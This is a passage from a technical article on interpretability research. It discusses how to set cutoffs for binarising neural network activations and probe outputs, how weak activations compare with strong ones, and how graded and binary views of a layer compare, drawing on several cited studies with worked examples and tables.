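2. For every possible split into a low and a high group, add up the squared distances of the activations from their group's average.
3. Put the cutoff at the split with the smallest total.

If a concept had activations of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.9 and 1.1, a cutoff of zero would count five of the six as active, while a cutoff at the natural break, between 0.04 and 0.9, would count two. Zero works even less well for independent component analysis, an older method in the same comparison, because its activations are never exactly zero.

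The method assumes that the activations form two groups, and it finds a break even when they don't. In the worked example, the rare positives barely alter the overall bell curve, so the best split of the projections is near the middle. The probe then flags almost half of all inputs, and 98 per cent of these lack the concept. Outliers can instead push the break too high. Adding an activation of 6 to the six values above would move the break above 1.1 and leave only the new value active.

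In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use a cutoff of zero for features from image models. They want to penalise features that signal different concepts at different strengths, and a higher cutoff could hide this behaviour. So even without labels, the right cutoff depends on what it is for.

Le Bail and colleagues chose the cutoff for another older method, ConceptSHAP, by fidelity. They started at 0.3 and lowered the cutoff to 0.2 or 0.1 if the remaining activations reproduced less than 80 per cent of the network's answers. This also needs no concept labels, but it tests whether the activations preserve the network's decisions rather than whether each concept is present.

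### Matching the base rate

1. Estimate the concept's base rate from labelled data.
2. Lower the cutoff until the probe declares the concept in that share of inputs.

The number of declared cases then equals the number of real cases, so precision equals recall. In the example, this happens at almost exactly the cutoff with the highest F1, but the two cutoffs may be further apart for other concepts.

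Kumar uses one cutoff for all labels, chosen so that the average number of declared labels per text matches the true average. Too many detections of a common label can therefore offset too few of a rare one. Matching each concept's detection rate to its own base rate avoids this, but doesn't ensure that the detections are correct. If a concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs, a useless probe matched to that rate would flag 1 per cent of inputs, and 99 per cent of those detections would be wrong. If the base rate changes and the researcher keeps matching the old one, even a good probe will declare too many or too few cases.

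A cutoff can legitimately be set to match an average, but not the true number of labels on each test input, because that number comes from the hidden answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers*, found this mistake throughout research on graph representations. Researchers in that field train a logistic regression for each label on fixed vectors, much as in a multi-label probe. Many then assumed they knew how many labels each test item had and predicted that number of top-scoring labels. On a protein dataset, this gave an F1 of 0.64 over all decisions, compared with 0.54 for cutoffs that didn't use the hidden answers.

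### Macro and micro F1

With several concepts, the best cutoffs also depend on how the researcher combines the results for each concept. Macro F1 is the average of the concepts' separate F1 values, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 is a single F1 calculated from the total correct detections, false alarms and misses across all concepts, so common concepts dominate it.

When outputs are calibrated, the cutoff that maximises macro F1 is, for each concept, half that concept's best F1. Micro F1 pools the decisions for all concepts into one fraction, so by the earlier proof they share a single best cutoff, which is half the best micro F1. The case for separate cutoffs is therefore weaker if the goal is micro F1, although they can still correct for calibration errors that differ between concepts.

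Suppose a second concept has a base rate of 30 per cent and the same separation of 2. Its best F1 is 0.77, at a cutoff of 0.38. In the table, that cutoff stays fixed while the one for the rare concept varies.

| Cutoff for the rare concept | F1, rare concept | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.544 | 0.753 |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.499 | 0.756 |
| Never declared | 0 | 0.383 | 0.754 |

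Micro F1 is slightly higher when the probe never outputs the rare concept than when it uses that concept's own best cutoff. Someone who wants to know which concepts a network represents would probably prefer macro F1, since missing a rare concept barely lowers micro F1. But the kind of cutoff that put "Platypus" on a third of the articles can raise macro F1, and good results for other concepts can hide the problem.

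Kumar gives a real example of a failure that was not apparent from micro F1. With one prompting method, a language model assigned the topic "earn" to every article in a news dataset, though it applies to about 40 per cent of them. Micro F1 was 41.6 per cent and macro F1 was 10.9 per cent. Asking about each topic separately raised macro F1 to 38.2 per cent, while micro F1 fell to 40.6 per cent.

Tuning a separate cutoff for each label can raise macro F1. Lin and colleagues report increases from 0.21 to 0.27 on a network of bloggers and from 0.18 to 0.48 on the protein data, compared with the equivalent of a 0.5 cutoff. They did not test a shared tuned cutoff, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from tuning each label's cutoff separately. For BERT on the GoEmotions comments, a shared tuned cutoff alone produced most of the improvement.

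Separate cutoffs can also lead a model to predict far too many labels. In *Hierarchical Image Classification using Entailment Cone Embeddings* (2020), each image had four correct labels, but the worst model with a separate cutoff for each class predicted 451 on average and 718 for one image. Its recall was high because it predicted so many labels.

### Cutoffs fitted to a few examples

The main weakness of separate cutoffs is that rare concepts have few positive examples, so a fitted cutoff may reflect chance. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains about ten positives. The F1 cutoff from the worked example has a true recall of 32 per cent, so the probe should find 3.2 of them on average. By the binomial distribution, it will find at most one in 12 per cent of such samples and at least five in 19 per cent. Measured recall would therefore be 10 per cent or less,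 or 50 per cent or more, in almost a third of samples. A search for the best cutoff compares many such unreliable figures and picks the cutoff with the best one.

A study of depression screening shows how far off a cutoff chosen from a sample can be. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled the questionnaire scores of 44,503 people, about 10 per cent of whom had major depression. In the full dataset, a cutoff of 8 gave the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and found the best cutoff in each.

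| People per sample | Expected number with depression | Range of best cutoffs | Samples with a best cutoff of 7, 8 or 9 | Average overstatement of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 to 21 | 45% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 to 11 | 79% | 1.8 points |

All samples came from the same population, so differences between groups of people could not explain the spread. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the average estimate of recall was close to the true value at every sample size.

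F1 is especially prone to this problem. If a useless probe is tested on 1,000 inputs with ten positives, the best cutoff for new data is one that declares the concept present in every input, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. But if one positive lands among the 90 highest scores by chance, a cutoff just below that positive's score will give a higher F1 on the sample. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse. In their simulations with low base rates, the fitted cutoffs usually marked only a small fraction of inputs as positive, even with a million examples.

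A cutoff set by a fixed false positive rate is less affected because it relies on negatives, which are plentiful for a rare concept. With 990 negatives, a cutoff intended for a 1 per cent rate will usually have a true rate between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. Recall at that cutoff is still uncertain if it is measured on only ten positives.

The minimum precaution is to choose the cutoff on one set of examples and measure its performance on another. *InterPLM* selects its features and cutoffs on validation data and calculates F1 on test data. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* applies its tuned cutoffs once to the test set and reports those results separately from its main ones. Using separate examples keeps the measured performance from being overstated on average, but it doesn't improve the cutoff itself.

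Cross-validation uses scarce positive examples more efficiently. Lin and colleagues describe a procedure in which the researcher divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one and finds the best cutoff on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the researcher averages the cutoffs and trains a final classifier on all the data. With ten positives and five parts, however, each cutoff depends on only about two positives. The researcher can instead pool the held-out scores from all five rounds and choose one cutoff using all ten positives, provided that the five classifiers' scores are on similar scales.

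Even averaged cutoffs overfit rare labels, so Lin and colleagues add a fallback rule from earlier research. If a label's best F1 on the validation data is below a set minimum, the cutoff becomes the highest validation score, and the classifier almost never assigns the label. They choose the minimum with a further round of cross-validation. The rule would prevent the "Platypus" problem, but it could also hide a rare concept that the network represents. An interpreter should therefore record a concept that falls below the minimum as undecided instead of absent.

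Pooling uses data from other concepts to help set the cutoff for a rare one. A simple version converts the cutoffs to logits and takes a weighted average of the concept's own cutoff and a shared one, with weights n / (n + k) and k / (n + k), where n is the concept's number of positive examples and k controls the strength of pooling. With n = 10 and k = 30, a fitted cutoff of 0.05 and a shared cutoff of 0.20 give about 0.14. A concept with 1,000 positives would keep almost the same cutoff. Cross-validation can choose k. Pooling helps if the concepts' ideal cutoffs are similar, but it moves an unusual concept's cutoff in the wrong direction.

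Levis and colleagues also suggest smoothing the score distributions before choosing a cutoff, and bootstrapping, which means repeating the search on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. If the fitted cutoff ranges from 0.05 to 0.40 across these samples, the data hardly constrain it.

Searching over units as well as cutoffs makes a chance match even more likely. Klotz and colleagues found that larger sparse autoencoders get higher matching scores partly because they offer more features to choose from, so they run the same search on an untrained autoencoder and subtract its F1 score. The same control would work for a search over cutoffs.

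## Whether weak activations are signal or noise

A cutoff discards every score below it, however carefully a researcher fits it. This loses useful information only if the weak scores contain some. The best evidence that they are mostly noise comes from research on individual tokens, where a few very high scores reveal a concept better than the average of all scores does. Experiments that change a unit's activations and measure the effect on the network's answers provide the best evidence that weak scores matter.

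### Tokens with and without the concept

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used datasets in which people had marked where each concept occurs, such as the part of a photograph that shows wood or the part of a text that expresses joy. In image models, each token covers a small patch of the picture. They scored each token by projecting its representation onto the concept's direction. For comparison, they used only tokens from inputs without the concept. They left out unmarked tokens from inputs with the concept because information can spread from one token to its neighbours.

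In OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs labelled by material, the scores of tokens without the concept formed a rough bell curve around zero in every layer. Goldberg and colleagues measured the share of tokens with the concept that scored above the 98th percentile of that curve. This share was small in early layers and rose with depth, but its average peaked at only about 40 per cent. It was generally lower for text. Still, most images with a concept had at least one token above that cutoff.

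Goldberg and colleagues conclude that most tokens with a concept are hard to tell apart from tokens without it. The 40 per cent figure alone doesn't establish this, because two very different situations could produce it. If the scores of tokens without the concept follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their 98th percentile is 2.05.

- If the concept raises every token's score by 1.8, 40 per cent of the tokens pass. The other 60 per cent are weaker but still informative, and a random token with the concept outscores a random token without it 90 per cent of the time.
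- If the concept raises 39 per cent of the scores by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged, 40 per cent also pass. The weak scores are then pure noise.

The published distributions seem to lie between these extremes, because scores for examples with the concept overlap heavily with scores for examples without it but have a long upper tail.

The labels also make weak scores look worse than they are. When people mark a whole sentence as joyful, words such as "the" and "and" are counted as joyful too, even though a low score on them may be correct.

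### How attention widens the gaps at the top

Goldberg and colleagues trace the long tail to attention, the step in which a network updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from the other tokens. A network has many attention heads, each with its own way of setting the weights. Their theory concerns a head in which the concept's direction determines both the weights and what the head adds to each token. If sᵢ is the score of token i, the update is

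new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ × Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·sⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(γ·sᵢ·sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(γ·sᵢ·sₖ).

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i. The positive number γ sets how strongly the concept affects the weights, and λ sets how much of the weighted average the head adds.

In an invented example, 17 of 20 tokens score 0 and the other three score 1, 2 and 3. Let γ be 0.3 and λ be 0.5.

| Score before | Weighted average of all scores | Score after | Gap to the row above |
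|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.47 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 3.73 | 1.26 |

Every gap was 1 before the update. All three have grown, and the one at the top has grown most, because a token with a high score gives more weight to other tokens with high scores. In general, Goldberg and colleagues prove that

new gap = (1 + λγV) × old gap,

where V is a weighted variance of the scores and is always positive. They also prove that gaps grow faster towards the top when the weighted scores have a positive skew, with many low values and a few high ones.

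The effect wears off after many such updates, because nearly all the weight then falls on the most extreme tokens. The high-scoring tokens therefore all receive almost the same addition, and the ratios between their scores approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks have too few layers to reach that point.

In this idealised version, the gaps between weak scores also grow, though more slowly, and the tokens stay in the same order. Weak scores become unreliable only when the theory includes disturbances from the rest of the network, which can shrink or reverse small gaps while large ones continue to grow. The theory also assumes that the skew already exists and doesn't explain where it comes from.

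Goldberg and colleagues looked for such heads in three models and found at least one for every concept in each model. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing the heads that best fitted the description reduced the gap between the top 5 per cent of scores and middling scores more than removing random heads did.

### Averaging the scores or taking the highest

To judge whether a whole text contains a concept, a researcher has to combine its token scores into one number, a step called pooling. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, 18 with a score of 0 and two with a score of 4. The maximum is 4, but the average is 0.4, which looks like a weak activation even though two tokens clearly show the concept.

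Real scores vary, so a fair comparison has to allow for texts that score high by chance. Here, each ordinary token's score is drawn independently from the same normal distribution as before. Each method uses a cutoff that 5 per cent of texts without the concept pass. The table shows the share of texts with the concept that pass.

| How the concept appears | Recall, average | Recall, maximum |
|---|---|---|
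| Two of 20 tokens are higher by 4 | 56% | 99% |
| Two of 200 tokens are higher by 4 | 14% | 91% |
| All 20 tokens are higher by 0.8 | 97% | 37% |

The maximum works much better than the average when a concept is concentrated in a few words, especially in a long text. In the last row, the concept is spread over many words. Only about 10 per cent of those tokens pass the 98th percentile, and someone looking at them one at a time might dismiss the rest as noise. But averaging cancels out most of the random variation, so the average detects nearly every text that contains the concept. Whether weak scores are useful therefore depends partly on how the concept is spread over the input.

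Goldberg and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a 2024 model. They used linear probes and validation data to choose the layer and cutoff for each concept and method. The table gives average F1 on test data. "Summary vector" means a special token that represents the whole image. Texts have no such token, so for them it means the average of the token representations, scored with a separately trained probe. "Direct question" means asking the model whether the concept is present.

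| Dataset | Average score | Summary vector | Direct question | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (school essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
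| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The maximum came first on all six datasets. It also had the highest average F1 in 47 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of concept direction.

The GoEmotions result needs some caution because Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround each comment with neutral sentences, so that they would know which part of the text expressed the emotion. This padding dilutes an average but hardly affects a maximum. Padding can't fully explain the maximum's success, though, because they padded a set of sarcastic tweets in the same way and the maximum led in only one of eight set-ups. They don't know why. Sarcasm may depend on how a whole remark fits its context, which would spread the evidence over many tokens.

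They kept the maximum rule and lowered the cutoff in steps to find out how much of the upper tail is useful. F1 was usually highest when the cutoff let through only the top 5 to 10 per cent of scores from tokens with the concept, and it fell as the cutoff let through more. A fixed share of 10 per cent for every concept also worked fairly well. It beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets and lost only on the essays, where it scored 0.52 against 0.55.

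This is the strongest evidence for treating weak scores as noise, but the maximum rule causes part of the decline. One token above the cutoff is enough to trigger the rule, so longer texts are more likely to produce false alarms. If 2 per cent of tokens without the concept pass the cutoff, and tokens are independent, a 20-token text without the concept has a 33 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 200-token text has a 98 per cent chance. The experiment therefore shows that one weak score is poor evidence, but not that many weak scores together are.

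Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. Their F1 was similar at every cutoff, and the maximum did no better than the average on most datasets (both scored 0.58 on COCO). Goldberg and colleagues suggest that training an autoencoder to keep few features active already suppresses weak responses, which would leave less noise for a cutoff to remove. But some noise can survive, as Le Bail and colleagues found when they had to discard tiny activations.

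A token can also score weakly because the concept direction is imperfect, even when the concept is present. Most inputs with a concept had at most about one very high score for every five human-marked tokens, too few to show where the concept begins and ends. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the representations of each input's highest-scoring tokens and used that average in place of the general concept direction. They then applied nine standard methods for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a result. On COCO and the essays, the maps from all nine methods matched the human markings at least as well as they did with the general direction. A direction fitted to one input may therefore pick up parts of the concept that the general direction misses.

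### Effects over a unit's whole range

Some evidence that weak activations are signal comes from ResNet-50, an older image network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set one neuron at a time to zero and ran the network on 50,000 images. For each image, they measured the change in accuracy and in loss, the penalty for a poor prediction, and combined the two into a single measure of the neuron's impact. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total impact came from the highest-ranked images.

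| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Many methods for labelling neurons use only the top of this range. A label based on the 100 most activating images describes the part of the range responsible for 1.5 per cent of a neuron's impact. Per image, the impact was about 17 times as large in the top 0.2 per cent as in the bottom half, but far more images have weak or middling activations, and their effects add up.

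Two features of the method probably exaggerate the role of weak activations. First, Oikarinen and Weng added up the impacts without regard to sign, so an image counts equally whether the neuron helped or hurt the prediction, and random changes in the output from removing a neuron also count as impact. Second, they replaced activations with zero. If a neuron has an activation of about 0.5 on most images, later layers have adapted to that value, so setting it to zero disturbs the network even on images where 0.5 is unrelated to the content. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would avoid this.

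Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether concepts can predict a neuron's activations across the whole range. They described each neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and fitted the weights on images from the whole range. A separate model then estimated how likely each concept was to be present in new images, and they used the weighted sum of these estimates to predict the activations. For neurons in the last block, predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which focuses on the images that activate a neuron most.

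That is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones scored 0.07, where 0 means doing no better than the neuron's average and 1 means reproducing the network's behaviour perfectly. Most of these neurons' activity across their range therefore remains unexplained. It could be noise or involve concepts that the method doesn't capture.

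Weak activations can also make it harder to label a neuron well. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) tried matching neurons to concepts by the cosine similarity between their values over all images. This worked poorly, and they suspected that it gave too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

### Suppressing only part of a feature's activations

Removing only some of a unit's activations is another way to test whether they all mean the same thing. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tried to stop language models from recognising one concept, such as sports news, without impairing their recognition of others. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, and sparse autoencoders trained on it.

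Full masking sets the units most active for the target concept to zero whatever their value. The other methods are partial. Range masking, the method of Haider and colleagues, sets to zero only the values in a unit's usual range for the target concept. The method that Fereidouni and colleagues propose, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), is more gradual. It uses the same range but estimates how likely each value x is to come from the target concept rather than one of the others:

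π(x) = f_target(x) / Σ f_m(x), and new x = (1 − π(x)) · x.

Here f_m(x) is how common the value x is when concept m is present, and the sum runs over all the concepts. Suppose there are two concepts and a value of 3 is four times as common with sport as with business. Then π is 0.8, and the method reduces the activation from 3 to 0.6. A value equally common with both is only halved.

The table gives the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, in percentage points, for the model's own neurons and for one of the four autoencoders.

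| Concepts | Neurons, APP | Neurons, full masking | Autoencoder, APP | Autoencoder, full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 11.5 | 30.2 | 0 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 9.6 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 11.3 | 16.9 | 39.9 | 27.5 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 13.4 | 50.7 | 38.2 |

Full masking was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons across all four autoencoders, counting accuracy and the model's confidence separately. It also damaged general text prediction the most in every experiment. For news topics, it raised the autoencoder model's perplexity by 4.8, whereas APP raised it by 0.2.

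Range masking provides a cleaner comparison with full masking than APP does, because APP and full masking don't change the same set of units. Range masking starts from the units most active for the concept, as full masking does, but leaves values outside the typical range unchanged. It did better than full masking in 38 of the 40 comparisons. As in the earlier work of Haider and colleagues, part of that advantage may come from changing fewer activations.

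On the model's own neurons, full masking was the worst method in two of ten comparisons and the best in two others. In a preprint of the study with partly different datasets, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found it worst in only one of ten. Results may differ between neurons and autoencoder features because a feature's values for different concepts overlap less than a neuron's do. Fereidouni and colleagues measured this separation with a score that is 0 when a unit's values have the same distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. For news topics, the average score was 0.37 for neurons and 0.71 for features of the autoencoder in the table. Partial suppression was generally more selective where the score was higher.

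The study supports keeping graded values but provides little evidence about weak ones in particular. APP suppresses an activation according to how typical its value is of the target concept. It will heavily suppress a weak activation that is typical of the target and leave a strong one almost untouched if it is typical of something else.

### Why the findings are compatible

The two sides use "weak" differently. Goldberg and colleagues call a score weak if a token without the concept could easily have it. Oikarinen and Weng call an activation weak if it falls outside a neuron's highest few per cent, whatever the image shows. A value that is useless for detecting a particular concept can still affect the network.

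One of Oikarinen and Weng's neurons activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Someone using the neuron to find snow should set a high cutoff, because the dogs are false alarms, but a description of the neuron should include them. Both conclusions fit the earlier evidence that a neuron can have different meanings in different activation ranges.

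The claims conflict if someone extends them beyond the results. Goldberg and colleagues' results don't show that a network ignores weak activations, because detecting a concept doesn't show what the network uses. Oikarinen and Weng's results also don't show that every weak activation is a faint instance of the concept in the neuron's label.

The output of 0.31 for surprise in the sentence about the new job could therefore have several explanations. If the probe averaged over tokens, one word may have scored very high and the rest near zero, or every word may have scored slightly above normal. The output may also reflect another concept that resembles surprise. Looking at the token scores would show whether the average came from one word or all of them, but ruling out a similar concept requires labelled examples.

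### An experiment to separate weak signal from noise

The easiest first test is a calibration check. Suppose 5 per cent of sentences express surprise, and a researcher collects 200 new sentences with probe outputs between 0.25 and 0.35. About 10 of them should express surprise if the outputs are noise, and about 60 if the probe is calibrated. A result near 60 would show that these outputs are informative.

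This doesn't show whether the weak token scores contribute anything, because the information could come from one strong token that pooling has diluted. To test that, the researcher can select inputs in which no token passes the high cutoff, and pair each input that has the concept with one that lacks it but has the same length and maximum score, so that the maximum can't distinguish them. If the average of the remaining scores still ranks the inputs with the concept higher, the weak scores contain information about it.

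With 100 inputs of each kind, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a value above roughly 0.58 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researcher should also repeat the test with random directions, because the two groups may differ in some general way that almost any direction would detect.

Testing whether the network uses the weak activations requires an intervention. The researcher would replace only the weak activations along the concept's direction with the average value for inputs that lack the concept, then ask the model something that depends on the concept and record whether its answers shift away from the concept. The sign of each shift matters because random disturbances push answers both ways and tend to cancel out. Equally large changes along random directions would serve as a control.

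None of the studies above ran this combination of tests. If weak scores passed the ranking test but had no specific effect on the answers, they would be useful to an interpreter, but there would be no evidence that the network relies on them. If they affected the answers but couldn't rank the inputs, they would probably represent something other than the named concept, as with the dogs in the snow neuron. Scores that failed both tests could be treated as noise for that concept, but only in the layer tested, because the separation between tokens with and without a concept changes with depth.

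## What is lost and gained when the same activations are made binary

Even if weak activations contain information, an interpreter may be able to do without it. To find out, a researcher can binarise a set of activations and compare the two versions on the same task. A drop in performance can have two causes:

binarising loss = graded performance − binary performance at the best cutoff

placement loss = binary performance at the best cutoff − binary performance at the cutoff used

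Only the binarising loss is an argument against yes-or-no values as such. A simple model shows how much the two losses can differ in size. Suppose that many independent units each have a normally distributed activation with variance 1, and that the presence of a concept raises each mean from 0 to a small value d. The sum of n graded activations then has a mean d√n standard deviations higher for inputs with the concept than for inputs without it.

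With a cutoff at t, the concept raises each unit's chance of exceeding t by about d·f(t), where f(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. If q is the share of activations above t, the separation becomes d√n · f(t) / √(q(1 − q)). The binary version therefore needs q(1 − q) / f(t)² times as many units to match the graded one.

| Cutoff | Activations above it | Units needed, relative to the graded version |
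|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.6 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 69 times |

At the best cutoff, a moderately larger set of units makes up for binarising. A badly placed cutoff can cost far more.

### Two views of a layer

*Formal Conceptual Views in Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) proposed a graded and a binary way of describing what a network has learned. Its later revision, *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, compares the two on the last hidden layer of image classifiers.

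The many-valued conceptual view is two tables of graded numbers. Each row of the object view gives every neuron's activation for one image. Each row of the class view gives the weights that connect the neurons to one class's output. The symbolic conceptual view applies a cutoff to both tables to produce the yes-or-no attributes that Formal Concept Analysis requires. Each neuron gives two such attributes, "above the cutoff" and "not above the cutoff".

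Hirth and Hanika tested a view by assigning each image to the class with the nearest row and measuring fidelity, the share of images for which this class matched the network's prediction. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs and 24 networks that were available in July 2022. The cutoff was zero for both tables.

| Network | Activation function | Fidelity, graded | Fidelity, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
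| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| MobileNetV1 | ReLU | 0.575 | 0.036 |
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |

The high graded figures are less surprising than they look. If o is an image's row, w a class's row and b the class's bias, the network chooses the class with the highest o·w + b. The nearest class is the one with the smallest

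|o − w|² = |o|² + |w|² − 2o·w.

Since |o|² is the same for every class, the nearest class is the one with the highest o·w − |w|²/2. The two rules nearly always agree when o·w is large compared with the other terms. That fits the results, because the average activation was 94 in ResNet152V2 and 0.4 in MobileNetV1. The graded view also depends on which measure the interpreter chooses. When Hirth and Hanika replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each row, the fidelity of ResNet152V2 fell from 0.999 to 0.314.

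### Why a cutoff of zero fails for ReLU

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. Most of these networks also average each neuron's activation over many positions in the image, and a single positive position makes the average positive. As a result, nearly every neuron is above zero for nearly every image. The following invented example has four neurons and two classes.

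| | Graded values | Cutoff of 0 | Cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, photograph of a dog | 3.1, 0.2, 0.4, 2.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Activations, photograph of a boat | 0.3, 2.8, 3.3, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Weights, class "dog" | 0.9, −0.5, −0.3, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | |
| Weights, class "boat" | −0.4, 0.7, 0.8, −0.2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | |

With a cutoff of 0, the two photographs have identical binary activations, but with a cutoff of 1, each matches its class exactly. If every image has only ones, the nearest class is always the one with the most positive weights. With 1,000 classes, fidelity should then be around 0.001, and seven of the 16 ReLU networks had a fidelity of 0.001 or less.

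VGG16 probably did better because its neurons can be exactly zero, since it doesn't average over positions just before this layer. Swish, the activation function in the EfficientNet models, can output small negative values. The average activation in EfficientNet-B7 was −0.04, so a cutoff of zero separates its high activations from its low ones.

The collapse of ResNet152V2 therefore looks mostly like a placement loss. But Hirth and Hanika didn't try other cutoffs on the ImageNet networks, so the size of the binarising loss there is unknown.

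### The same cutoff with four activation functions

A smaller experiment separates the two losses better. Hirth and Hanika trained networks to recognise 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables in the Fruits-360 dataset, with ten networks for each combination of activation function and number of neurons in the last hidden layer. The table gives average fidelity in per cent.

| Activation function | Graded, 16 neurons | Binary, 16 neurons | Graded, 512 neurons | Binary, 512 neurons |
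|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 98.3 | 94.3 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| ReLU | 99.7 | 79.9 | 99.9 | 88.2 |
| Swish | 99.5 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 86.7 |
| Linear | 99.9 | 55.5 | 99.9 | 81.5 |

The linear networks give the clearest evidence of a loss from binarising. A cutoff of zero split their activations almost exactly in half. Hirth and Hanika also tried averages, medians and a separate median for each neuron, but zero consistently gave good fidelity by comparison. Even with a cutoff of zero, the 16-neuron networks lost 44 percentage points. The 512-neuron networks lost 18, which fits the idea that extra units can partly make up for binarising.

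Tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1 and pushes strong values towards the two ends. Many activations are therefore already nearly binary, and rounding them to "above" or "below" changes little. With 64 or more neurons, fidelity was about 99.8 per cent with graded activations and 97.7 per cent with binary ones.

ReLU also did much better here than on ImageNet. Roughly half of the activations in these networks were above zero, so the same cutoff distinguished between images. Checking how many activations lie above a proposed cutoff would have revealed the problem with ResNet152V2 before anyone calculated its fidelity.

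### A decision tree that works only on binary values

In one comparison, Hirth and Hanika found that decision trees reproduced neural networks' answers far better from binary activations than from graded ones. They trained five Tanh networks on Fruits-360, each with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer. For VGG16, whose own accuracy was 0.988, a tree reached 0.017 on the graded values and 0.972 on the binary ones. Guessing would give about 0.008. Across all five networks, trees reached 0.007 to 0.018 on graded values and 0.857 to 0.975 on binary ones.

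Missing information can't explain the decision tree's failure on graded values. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether neuron 5 is above 0.3, with cutoffs set during training. On graded values, it could use a cutoff of zero for each neuron, which would give it all the information in the binary values. The nearest-class method also reached an accuracy of 0.988 on the same graded values.

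Hirth and Hanika don't explain how they trained the trees. One plausible explanation for the gain is that they trained them on the class view, which has one row of weights per class, and then applied them to the images' activations. Weights and activations have different scales, so a cutoff learned from one may be useless for the other. Binarising keeps only whether each value is above zero, which is comparable between the two tables. If so, binarising helped by providing a common scale, and standardising the graded values might have helped too.

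The binary view also makes logical rules possible, though these can be weak. One rule, with a confidence of about 0.54, predicts that a fruit is orange when three particular neurons are not above zero. The resulting concept lattice is also hard to read, with about 130,000 formal concepts for 16 neurons and more than three million for 32.

### What perfect class separation means

Hirth and Hanika report a class separation of 1.0 for all 24 ImageNet networks, meaning that no two of the 1,000 classes have the same pattern of weights above and below zero. They conclude that perfect classification from the binary view is possible in theory. But class separation compares only the classes' patterns, not the images'. If nearly all images have the same binary pattern in ResNet152V2, no classifier can use those patterns to sort them by class, even though each class has its own.

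Perfect separation is also easy to achieve with so many neurons. Even the smallest of these layers has 1,024, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ binary patterns, so 1,000 rows of random weights would almost certainly all have different patterns.

The measure is more informative for the Fruits-360 networks with 16 neurons, which allow only 65,536 patterns. InceptionV3 had the same pattern for a kind of cherry and a plum, and EfficientNet-B0 had the same pattern for two kinds of apple. The graded weights differed between the classes in each pair, but a cutoff of zero erased those differences. The practical effect was small, since each network had only one such pair among the 131 classes, and accuracy hardly changed.

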